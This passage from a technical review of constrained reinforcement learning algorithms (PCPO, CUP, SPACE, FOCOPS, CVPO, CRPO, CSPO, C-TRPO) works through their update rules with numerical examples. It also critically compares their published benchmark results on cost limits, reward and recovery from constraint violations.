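The parameter projection averages these constraints over sampled states, because a network cannot easily satisfy one constraint per state. In the notation used here, it then maximises

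$$g^{T}\Delta-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+a^{T}\Delta\le0,$$

where $\omega$ is a penalty weight that the designer chooses. Chow and colleagues point out that the averaged constraint is the same as CPO's. The problem as a whole is closer to PCPO with KL projection, which solves it with $1/\eta$ in place of $\omega$. With $\omega=40$, the worked example gives $(0.04,\,-0.04)$, exactly PCPO's update. The main difference is that PCPO recalculates its step size every time.

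The action projection works while the car is driving. The network proposes an action $u_0$, and a final layer replaces it with the closest action, in L2 distance, that satisfies the linearised constraint for the current state. If $w$ is the gradient of future cost with respect to the action, $u_k$ is the old policy's action and $\xi$ is the allowed rise in cost, the result is

$$u=u_0-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{w^{T}(u_0-u_k)-\xi}{w^{T}w}\right)w.$$

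The published formula has a plus sign in front of the correction, which would move the action the wrong way. The correction is PCPO's L2 projection applied to actions instead of parameters. Because the layer is part of the network, reward training takes the correction into account, whereas PCPO's reward step ignores the projection that follows it. In many of the simulated tasks, the action projection converged faster than the parameter projection and violated the constraint less.

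### SPACE: a projection towards a baseline policy

SPACE extends PCPO with a baseline policy, which may be unsafe or collect little reward. After the usual TRPO step, SPACE projects the policy onto the set of policies whose expected discounted divergence from the baseline is at most $r$. It then projects the result onto the cost constraint set. Because this projection comes last, the cost limit takes priority over staying near the baseline.

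A fixed $r$ causes trouble in two situations. If the baseline breaks the cost limit, a small region around it may contain no safe policy at all. If the baseline is safe but slow, a small region keeps the car slow too. Yang and colleagues therefore start with a small $r$ and increase it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous policy. In their experiments the rule is

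$$r_{k+1}=r_k+v\,b_k^2,$$

with a constant $v$ that they found had little effect on performance. They prove that a large enough increase of this form makes the region overlap the constraint set. The square is plausible, since the KL divergence between a policy and the constraint boundary also grows with $b^2$ in the quadratic model. The region never shrinks, so the baseline's influence can only weaken.

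The published formula for the update doesn't quite carry out the three steps. It calculates the final cost correction from the reward step alone and leaves out the change in cost from the projection towards the baseline. Suppose in the worked example that the baseline constraint has gradient $(1,-1)$ and the current policy exceeds it by 0.2. The reward step leads to $(0.1,\,0.2)$, and KL projection towards the baseline moves the policy to $(0.08,\,0.28)$, which raises the linearised cost from 0.3 to 0.36. The published formula removes only 0.3 and ends at $(0.02,\,0.04)$, which is 0.06 over the limit. A correct final projection would end at $(0.008,\,-0.008)$. The formula undercorrects whenever moving towards the baseline raises the cost, which is likely when the baseline is unsafe.

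Under SPACE's convergence theorem, which applies to a simplified problem with fixed convex sets, the method reaches a point within $\epsilon$ of stationarity after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, given suitable step sizes. The theorem's other claim, that the reward rises at every update until then, is false for L2 projection. In the earlier example where L2 projection moves away from the optimum at $(0,0)$, the first update lowers the reward whatever its step size. This remains true if we add a baseline region too large to affect the update.

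### FOCOPS: from any policy to a network policy

FOCOPS accounts for the cost limit in its first step. That step solves CPO's joint problem, with the same trust region, over all possible policies instead of only those a particular network can represent. The second step projects the solution onto the network's policies, and would be unnecessary if the network could represent any policy.

Removing the network from the first step makes an exact solution possible. If the current policy satisfies the constraint, the best policy is

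$$\pi^*(u|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(u|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,u)-\nu A_C(s,u)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature and $\nu$ is the multiplier. Each old probability rises or falls according to the action's reward advantage minus its weighted cost advantage. A higher temperature makes the change smaller. Suppose a car drives fast with probability 0.5, and driving fast adds 1 to both reward and cost. At a temperature of 1.5, the new probability is 0.66 if $\nu=0$ and 0.34 if $\nu=2$.

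The exact $\tau$ and $\nu$ come from a second optimisation problem, which requires a normalising constant for every state. This takes too much computation for large problems, so the practical algorithm keeps $\tau$ fixed and learns $\nu$ from the measured violation. Like CUP, it ignores the difference between the current policy's cost and the target's. With a learned $\nu$, the target policy may break the cost limit.

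The projection minimises the average KL divergence of the network policy from $\pi^*$ by gradient steps. It drops any state where the network has already moved more than $\delta$ from the old policy. With the linear and quadratic approximations, the minimum is at

$$\Delta=\frac1\tau H^{-1}(g-\nu a),$$

apart from a constant factor in $a$ that the multiplier absorbs. PCPO with KL projection has the same form. PCPO recalculates the step size and the weight on cost from each batch, while FOCOPS fixes the first and learns the second.

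*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS) bounds the target policy's cost with the same constants as CPO's bound. The bound requires the exact $\tau$ and $\nu$ and a current policy within the cost limit. It applies before the target is projected onto the network policies, so it doesn't limit the cost of the network policy that the car then runs. In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues also classify FOCOPS as a two-step method, although CUP projects onto the constraint set.

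### CVPO: fitting the network to a safe target

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar target policy differently. Its method, CVPO, treats high reward as an event that has already happened and infers which safe actions probably led to it. It does this with expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables by alternating between two steps. The E-step finds the target policy, and the M-step fits the network to it.

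CVPO's E-step maximises reward subject to the cost limit and a limit on the KL divergence from the current policy. Its solution has the same exponential form as the FOCOPS target, with values in place of advantages. Unlike FOCOPS, CVPO solves for the temperature and the multiplier at every update. It samples several actions in each recorded state, estimates their values and solves a convex problem with two unknowns. This takes more computation than a learned multiplier, but the multiplier doesn't lag.

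CVPO can also reuse states recorded under earlier policies, while PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS train on trips that the current policy has just driven. CVPO therefore needs less driving, which means fewer collisions during training. The reuse also changes the constraint, because the E-step limits the average future cost from the recorded states, whereas $J^C$ is the expected cost from the start of a trip. The two can differ considerably if most collisions happen late in a trip.

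The M-step raises the probability that the network gives to the target's actions, within its own KL limit. This is supervised learning, equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the target from the network. FOCOPS minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction can affect safety. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead of a car, and the target policy swerves left half the time and right half the time. A normal distribution fitted in CVPO's direction has its mean in the middle, so the car's most likely action is to drive straight at the obstacle. A fit in FOCOPS's direction tends to settle on one side if the two peaks are narrow and far apart. CVPO's KL limit makes each move towards the middle smaller, but repeated fits would still lead there.

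Liu and colleagues prove three results. The first is that a lower bound from the inference formulation never decreases, as long as some safe policy is close enough to the current one. This bound combines the target's reward with a penalty for the target's divergence from the network policy, so the network policy's reward can still fall.

The second result limits the cost after an M-step from a safe policy:

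$$J^C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ h+\frac{(1-\gamma)+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the M-step's KL limit. The first term of the fraction alone is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is already the whole bound from Kakade and Langford's identity. The result is therefore weaker than the identity for every $\epsilon$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, it allows an excess of $240\,\epsilon_C$ instead of $100\,\epsilon_C$.

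The third result is more useful and applies when the M-step's KL limit is smaller than the E-step's. After one bad M-step from a safe policy, the next E-step still has a solution because the old, safe policy is within the E-step's KL limit. The network then has a safe target to return to, although it may need several updates to get there.

### CRPO: a reward step or a cost step

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses neither a projection nor a multiplier. It estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the cost is at most the limit $h$ plus a small tolerance, it takes an ordinary reward step. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. With several constraints, it picks any one that the policy violates. Either step can use TRPO, PPO or another standard method.

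CRPO starts reducing cost as soon as it measures a violation and stops as soon as the violation is gone. A learned multiplier may take many updates to do either. But unlike PCPO, CRPO runs the policy that the reward step produces.

The worked example shows the drawback of this. Suppose the policy is exactly at its limit, the tolerance is below 0.3 and both steps use TRPO. The first update moves by $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which raises the linearised reward by 0.8 and puts the policy 0.3 over the limit. The car drives a batch of trips with that policy before the second update. The second update moves by $(-0.063,\,-0.253)$, which lowers the cost by 0.316 and the reward by 0.76. After both updates, the reward is up by 0.04 and the policy is 0.016 under the limit. PCPO would have gained 0.16 in two updates without leaving the linearised boundary. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, all these changes shrink to a tenth,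 so smaller steps reduce the violation between updates.

What CRPO offers in return is a proof of convergence to the best safe policy, and not merely to a stationary point. The main theorem covers a problem with finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, a policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, and natural-gradient steps. After $T$ updates, with high probability, both the shortfall in reward and the violation are at most of order

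$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

The starting policy can be unsafe. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, and each update needs about four times as many steps to estimate the values, so the total work rises about sixteenfold.

The bound is loose for long horizons. With 100 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, it is $20{,}000/\sqrt T$, ignoring the unspecified constant. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, and the bound falls below 100 only after 40,000 updates.

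A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network in which only the first layer is trained. The same $1/\sqrt T$ rate holds, plus an error that shrinks with the network's width $m$ as $m^{-1/8}$, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues compare their violation rate with a $1/T^{1/4}$ rate for a method with a learned multiplier. Both rates are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that CRPO is faster.

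CRPO's guarantee applies to the policy it returns, which it picks at random from those that passed the cost check and so received a reward step. The theorems do not limit the cost of the other policies the car runs during training, and they do not cover the last policy, which most designers would keep.

### CSPO: the correction as a penalty

CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ (unrelated to CUP's penalty weight) of the L2 correction

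$$\Delta=-\frac{b}{a^{T}a}\,a.$$

Belouadah and colleagues apply only part of the correction because of noise, and a simple calculation supports this choice. Suppose each measurement of the violation has an independent random error, and the algorithm applies the correction directly, whether the cost is above or below the limit. With a full correction, the next policy's cost includes the whole error. With $\alpha=0.3$, it includes 30 per cent of each new error, and later corrections gradually remove that error, so the cost varies 42 per cent as much as with full corrections. With $\alpha=0.85$, it varies 86 per cent as much. However, smaller corrections slow recovery. Five corrections at $\alpha=0.3$ leave 17 per cent of the original violation, while two at $\alpha=0.85$ leave about 2 per cent.

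CSPO doesn't apply the correction as a separate step. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\ \hat J^C(\pi)-h)^2}{a^{T}a}.$$

At the current policy, the gradient of this penalty is $\alpha b\,a/(a^{T}a)$, which is the partial correction with its sign reversed. The algorithm needs no Fisher matrix. It calculates the denominator once per batch, then takes ordinary gradient steps on reward, penalty and a learned multiplier together.

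A single gradient step would make the intended correction only if the learning rate were 1 and nothing else affected the update, but the penalty competes with the reward. In the worked example with $b=0.5$, $\alpha=0.85$ and a multiplier of zero, the combined gradient is $(3.79,\,1.79)$, which still raises the cost. The cost would fall only if the violation exceeded 7.1 or the learned multiplier rose to about 2.8. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward, so if the reward were a hundredth as large, a violation of 0.07 would be enough. Belouadah and colleagues prove a similar threshold, which is inversely proportional to $\alpha$. PCPO's projection has no such threshold because it calculates the correction after the reward step.

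The penalty and its gradient are zero at every policy within the limit, so the penalty does not change the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. CSPO also scales both gradients the same way, which avoids the mismatch that can move PCPO's L2 version away from a true optimum.

Under smoothness assumptions, CSPO reaches an approximate solution of its surrogate problem within a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes up to 64 times as many steps. Belouadah and colleagues also suggest setting $\alpha$ to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1, which makes the correction smallest for small violations, where noise matters most. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives $\alpha=0.2$ and a cost of 50 or more gives a full correction.

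### C-TRPO: safety inside the trust region

A different way to avoid a projection is to change the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, do this in C-TRPO, which takes a single constrained step. They add a second term to the KL divergence that grows without limit as the new policy's slack approaches zero. With a logarithmic barrier, an old slack $x_k$ and a new slack $x$, the term is

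$$\beta\left(\frac{x_k}{x}-1-\log\frac{x_k}{x}\right).$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, one exact update can use at most about 13 per cent of the slack, even if the policy's behaviour hardly changes. PCPO and CPO can use all of it.

The barrier also changes the direction of the step well before the policy reaches the limit. To second order, it adds $\beta aa^{T}/x_k^2$ to the Fisher matrix, which restricts movement along the cost gradient. In the worked example with a slack of 0.1 and $\beta=1$, the C-TRPO update is $(0.126,\,-0.124)$. It gains 0.26 in linearised reward, compared with 0.32 for PCPO and 0.48 for CPO, but uses only 0.002 of the slack, so the policy stays away from the boundary for longer.

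Milosevic and colleagues' C-TRPO leaves the objective unchanged and puts a barrier in the measure of distance between policies, because an ordinary barrier penalty in the objective would shift the optimum. With exact calculations and a safe starting policy, C-TRPO would never violate the constraint. The practical algorithm must estimate the cost of a policy that has not yet run, so it can still exceed the limit, where the barrier is undefined. It then switches to steps that only lower the cost, much like CPO's recovery.

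### The methods side by side

The guarantees in the table hold under the assumptions described above, and several of them cover an idealised version of the algorithm.

| Method | First step | Second step | Distance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Reward step | Project onto the constraint set | KL or L2 | Loose cost bound per update |
| CUP | Reward step | Correct cost with a learned multiplier | KL | None for continuous states |
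| Chow's parameter projection | One constrained update | None | KL penalty | Near-safe updates if approximation errors are small |
| SPACE | Reward step | Project towards the baseline, then onto the constraint set | KL or L2 | Convergence to near-stationary points on fixed convex sets (KL) |
| FOCOPS | Best safe policy of any form | Fit the network | KL, network from target | Cost bound for the target only |
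| CVPO | Best safe policy of any form | Fit the network within a KL limit | KL, target from network | A safe target still exists after one bad fit |
| CRPO | Reward step or cost step | None | Depends on the optimiser | Convergence to the best safe policy at rate $1/\sqrt T$ |
| CSPO | Gradient steps on reward, penalty and multiplier | None | L2, inside the penalty | Convergence to near-stationary points of the surrogate problem |
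| C-TRPO | Reward step in a safe trust region | None, or recovery if unsafe | KL plus a barrier | No violations with exact updates from a safe start |

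## What do the experiments show?

PCPO and CUP each outperformed the alternatives in the paper that introduced it, but later comparisons don't confirm either result. In the 2020 PCPO paper, PCPO violated its constraints less than CPO. In the 2022 CUP paper, PCPO had a higher final cost than CPO on four of five tasks. In a 2026 comparison, CUP earned less reward than PPO with an ordinary learned penalty on a walking task and a navigation task. The tasks, settings and measures differed each time, so few of these results show whether separating the reward step from the projection helps.

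### PCPO against its baselines

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the gather, circle, traffic-light and bottleneck tasks. They compared it with CPO, a learned penalty, a fixed penalty, and TRPO, which ignores the cost and so shows how much reward is available without a constraint. They reported results for the two penalty methods only on the point robot. They used $\delta=10^{-4}$ for every algorithm and averaged each result over five runs. The cost limits were 5 in point circle, 0.1 in point gather, 10 in ant circle, 0.2 in ant gather and 0 in both traffic tasks.

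The learned penalty sacrificed too much reward. The fixed penalty achieved slightly more reward and came close to satisfying the constraint, but finding a good weight took a lot of effort. CPO was the strongest baseline. Yang and colleagues report that, across the tasks, PCPO had more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15 per cent more reward than existing methods.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" reports different measures for different tasks. For the point robot, it plots reward against the total cost since the start of training. At equal reward, PCPO's total was 66 times smaller than CPO's in point Circle and 15 times smaller in point Gather. The paper calls this total "constraint violation", but as described, it also includes cost that the limit allows. Suppose two methods both keep the cost at 4 under a limit of 5, but one needs 10 updates to reach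 a certain reward and the other needs 100. The slower method then has ten times the total, although neither has broken the constraint.

On the traffic tasks, "Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" reports 5.42 times less constraint violation for PCPO than for CPO in Bottleneck and 85.15 per cent less in Grid. These comparisons were not made at equal reward. The cost limit in both tasks is zero, so any cost counts as violation.

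"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" doesn't explain how its headline figure of 3.5 was calculated. The figure can't be a plain average of these ratios over the six tasks, because the 66 alone would add 11 to the average. The paper also doesn't specify which projection the ratios refer to. This matters in Grid, where PCPO with KL projection satisfied the constraint less well than TRPO did. That result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that only PCPO learned to satisfy the constraint in every task, unless the statement refers to the L2 version.

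### How the small step size favours PCPO

Using the same $\delta$ for every algorithm puts CPO at a disadvantage. It slows CPO's recovery much more than PCPO's, because the trust region doesn't limit PCPO's projection.

In the worked example, reducing the step size $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-4}$ raises CPO's total violation from 1.4 to 8.4 times PCPO's. Both methods start 0.5 over the limit, the linear model is assumed to be exact, and each total is the sum of the violations of all the policies that the method runs. PCPO runs only one policy over the limit, so its total is 0.5 at either step size. With $\delta=0.01$, CPO runs one policy at 0.5 and one at 0.184, for a total of 0.684. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, it runs 16 policies before it reaches the limit, for a total of 4.2.

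Achiam and colleagues had used a trust-region size of 0.01 for CPO. Some of PCPO's advantage in the published ratios probably comes from running CPO with steps a tenth as long as theirs. The advantage holds for anyone who needs such short steps, but a designer who chose CPO could otherwise use a larger trust region.

When the policy is within the limit, CPO's update gains at least as much linearised reward as PCPO's with KL projection, so PCPO's extra reward can't come from better individual updates there. It may come from the time CPO spends in recovery, when its updates don't take reward into account. In the harder versions of the tasks, Yang and colleagues saw CPO take more recovery steps than in the easier ones, and PCPO again earned more reward. CPO's line search may also have reduced its reward by shortening its steps.

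At equal total cost, PCPO earned more reward than CPO in five of the six tasks. Grid is missing from their list.

### CUP's benchmark results

In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues trained five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten random seeds per task. Their baselines included CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a learned multiplier). The table gives the average return (total reward per episode), then the average cost, over the last 500 iterations.

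| Task | Limit | CPO | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1030.17; 120.76 | 90.83; 174.80 | 1012.02; 112.45 | 1662.53; 101.31 | 1743.66; 99.11 |
| Hopper | 83 | 875.89; 76.6 | 214.90; 36.63 | 1010.2; 83.28 | 1687.72; 102.3 | 2025.56; 79.98 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.77; 42.07 | 37.73; 74.39 | 35.58; 54.91 | 28.15; 26.54 | 33.38; 23.31 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 326.95; 26.13 | 962.13; 48.66 | 322.11; 22.94 | 542.5; 20.04 | 1066.83; 19.91 |
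| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 237.54; 43.64 | 525.23; 50.80 | 243.35; 41.17 | 713.04; 47.73 | 768.65; 48.23 |

CUP's mean cost is under the limit in all five tasks, and it has the highest return in all but Swimmer. PCPO's mean cost is over the limit in four. In Humanoid-Circle it exceeds the limit by 0.80, well within the reported spread of 4.57, but in Swimmer it is three times the limit.

Some differences in cost are too small to separate safe methods from unsafe ones. In Humanoid, CUP counts as safe with a cost of 19.91 and FOCOPS as unsafe with 20.04, but this gap of 0.13 is smaller than either method's reported spread (0.36 for CUP and 0.19 for FOCOPS). CUP's lead over PCPO in return is also uncertain in that task, because CUP's return has a spread of 266. The difference in cost between CUP and PCPO is clear.

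In Ant, PCPO's return was less than a tenth of CPO's, and its cost was higher. If the projection had only been too weak, the policy should have earned a high return while breaking the limit. In Hopper, PCPO's cost was less than half the limit, but its return was only about a tenth of CUP's. Something seems to have gone wrong with the learning itself in both tasks, whether through poor estimates, unsuitable settings or a bug in the code.

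Yang and colleagues also trained on Safety Gym tasks with three seeds, too few to rank methods that perform similarly. They note that the initial policies of CPO and PCPO exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks, PointGoal and PointButton, and take this as support for their criticism of linear and quadratic approximations. This supports their criticism only if "initial" refers to the policies after the first few updates, because an approximation in the update can't affect a policy that hasn't been updated yet.

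The text and the table also disagree on Humanoid-Circle. According to the text, every method except PPO-Lagrangian learned a safe policy there, but in the table PPO-Lagrangian has the lowest cost and PCPO is slightly over the limit.

### Why does PCPO lead in one paper and trail in the other?

The two papers measure different parts of training. The 66-fold and 15-fold ratios use the cost of every policy since training began, while the CUP table covers only the last 500 iterations. A method that quickly brings a bad starting policy close to the limit but then stays slightly above it would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. That could explain a final cost slightly above the limit, as in Humanoid-Circle, but not one three times the limit.

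The amount of data per update may matter more. The robot tasks in the PCPO paper used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update, while CUP used 5,000. If PCPO had the same 5,000 steps in the CUP experiments, its estimates of the cost, the gradients and the Fisher matrix would have been much noisier. PCPO acts on each new estimate in full, whereas CUP's multiplier averages over many batches. PCPO still beat CPO when the PCPO paper tested it with only 500 steps per update, but those experiments used different tasks.

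The researchers who ran the baselines were also proposing competing methods. The PCPO team ran CPO, and the CUP team ran PCPO. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time on it. In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues varied CUP's step size and cost limit and found that it stayed stable, including in Swimmer with limits from 10 to 30. They don't describe a similar search for PCPO, though one might have improved its results.

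PCPO is also easy to implement wrongly. The printed formula omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a program that followed it could end up well over the limit in some tasks and well under it in others. The CUP table shows roughly this pattern, but other faults could produce it too.

### PCPO and CUP in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for CSPO, their penalty method based on the length of the cost gradient. They used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, each with a cost limit of 25. The walking and running tasks penalise excessive speed, and the navigation tasks penalise entering unsafe areas. They trained all methods in OmniSafe with five seeds, for 500 epochs of 20,000 time steps.

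The results are interquartile means over the last 100 epochs, which are averages of the middle half of the values. The table gives them for PCPO and CPO on four of the tasks.

| Task | PCPO return | PCPO cost | CPO return | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1728.74 | 18.5 | 3055.80 | 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 4706.07 | 14.7 | 6213.15 | 18.3 |
| Hopper | 1112.55 | 22.5 | 1639.22 | 28.1 |
| PointGoal | 19.82 | 27.1 | 22.58 | 26.9 |

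PCPO now stays within the limit for all three walking robots, including the ant and the humanoid, where it was far over the limit in the CUP paper. It exceeds the limit only in PointGoal, where CPO exceeds it by about as much. But PCPO earns less reward than CPO in all four tasks, by 12 to 43 per cent. The comparison in Hopper is uncertain because PCPO's results vary widely between seeds and CPO is over the limit.

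Belouadah and colleagues were promoting their own method but had no obvious reason to favour CPO over PCPO, so their comparison of the two is closer to neutral than those in either of the earlier papers. However, they didn't test PCPO as Yang and colleagues designed it. They set $\delta=0.01$, which is 100 times the original value and makes the reward step ten times as long for the same gradients. They also used damping and a line search. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, the default in OmniSafe's documentation, while the original robot tasks used layers of 64 and 32, but this difference is unlikely to matter much.

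The errors in OmniSafe's development version would matter more if they were also in the version that Belouadah and colleagues used. These errors would tend to produce a low return with cost below the limit, as in Ant and Humanoid. Until someone repeats the runs with corrected code, the results are weak evidence against PCPO itself, but they are a reason to be cautious about using OmniSafe's implementation of it.

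CUP did less well here than in its own paper. In Ant, its return was 2839.65 and its cost 26.6, against 3134.17 and 24.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. In PointButton, where a robot has to find and press the right button, CUP's return was 3.56 and its cost 30.1, against 9.05 and 24.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for CUP's cost include the limit in both tasks, so CUP may not have exceeded it. The evidence that CUP's return was lower is stronger, because the intervals for the returns don't overlap.

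### What final averages leave out

A final average can hide long periods over the limit. Suppose the cost limit is 25. One method holds the cost at 24 in every epoch, and another alternates between ten epochs at 14 and ten at 34. Both average 24, but the second exceeds the limit in half of its epochs.

Averaging over seeds causes a similar problem. If four runs end at a cost of 15 and one at 60, the mean is 24, which looks safe. The interquartile mean is only 15, because it discards the bad run. Discarding outliers makes sense when measuring typical return, but for safety the worst run may matter most.

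Belouadah and colleagues therefore add three measures of what happens during training:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost is above the limit, counted after the first 30 per cent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit, averaged over all violations.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

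Belouadah and colleagues report recovery results for CUP but not for PCPO or CPO. The table compares CUP with PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO. Its last three columns give what they call the number of violations. This must be a count of epochs over the limit, because separate violations would not fit into the run. In PointGoal, for example, 98 violations lasting 9.3 epochs each would take more than the 500 epochs available.

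| Task | Epochs to recover: CUP | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO | Epochs over the limit: CUP | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 9.3 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 98 | 112 | 66 |
| PointButton | 12.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 126 | 83 | 104 |
| CarGoal | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 118 | 141 | 117 |
| CarButton | 10.4 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 161 | 214 | 116 |
| Ant | 21.4 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 125 | 122 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 6.3 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 36 | 140 | 101 |
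| HalfCheetah | 30.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 90 | 110 | 40 |
| Hopper | 23.7 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 91 | 83 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 38.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 94 | 28 | 20 |

In Ant, CUP and CSPO spent almost the same number of epochs over the limit. But CUP took about four times as long to recover from each violation, so it must have had about six violations to CSPO's 24. At 20,000 steps per epoch, a CUP violation lasted about 430,000 steps. On a real robot that takes 20 steps per second, that would be about six hours over the limit, compared with about an hour and a half for CSPO. A final average would not show how long the violations lasted.

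CUP recovered more slowly than CSPO in every task and more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian in seven of the nine. One would expect slow recovery from a learned multiplier that starts near zero and changes by small amounts. CUP's multiplier also had a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.035 for the other two methods, so the lower rate may explain some of the delay. In Humanoid, however, CUP spent far fewer epochs over the limit than CSPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

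These measures have weaknesses. Time to safety is undefined for a violation that continues until the end of training, so leaving such violations out would make a method that never recovers look better than it is. Reward preservation can be higher for slow methods, because the policy has more time to improve during a long recovery. CUP's value in Hopper is 1.07, which means its return was higher after recovery than before. The ratio is also unreliable when returns are close to zero, as in CarButton, where CUP's value of 0.85 has a standard deviation of 0.44.

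Recovery times would be especially informative for PCPO, because fast recovery is its main claimed advantage over CPO. Violation frequency would capture only part of that advantage, because it leaves out the first 150 epochs, when a randomly initialised policy may still be far over the limit and PCPO's long projections should help most.

### Which comparisons test the two-step design?

The comparison between PCPO and CPO in the PCPO paper comes closest to isolating the effect of separating the steps. Both algorithms used the same tasks, networks, batch sizes and trust region, and both built their updates from the same kinds of gradients and Fisher matrix. CPO also had a line search, which PCPO lacked. The remaining problem is the shared step size. A fairer test would tune $\delta$ separately for each method and record the violation of every policy it runs. (The comparison of KL and L2 projection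 in the same paper changes only the metric, so it is cleaner, but both versions have two steps.)

PPO-Lagrangian is the natural control for CUP because both methods take PPO steps and learn a multiplier from the measured violation. PPO-Lagrangian applies reward and cost together, while CUP corrects the cost in a second round of gradient steps. The evidence that this separate correction helps is mixed. In the CUP paper, CUP had the higher return in four of five tasks and was within the limit in all of them, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four. In the 2026 results for Ant and PointButton, PPO-Lagrangian did better on both reward and cost, though different learning rates for the multiplier could account for some of this reversal.

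Compared with PCPO, CUP replaces the TRPO step with a PPO step, drops the Fisher matrix and the linear model of cost, and learns its multiplier instead of solving for it. Yang and colleagues attribute PCPO's poor results to its approximations, but any of the other changes could be responsible. Their table suggests that avoiding these approximations isn't enough, because PPO-Lagrangian also avoids them and still exceeded the cost limit in four of the five tasks.
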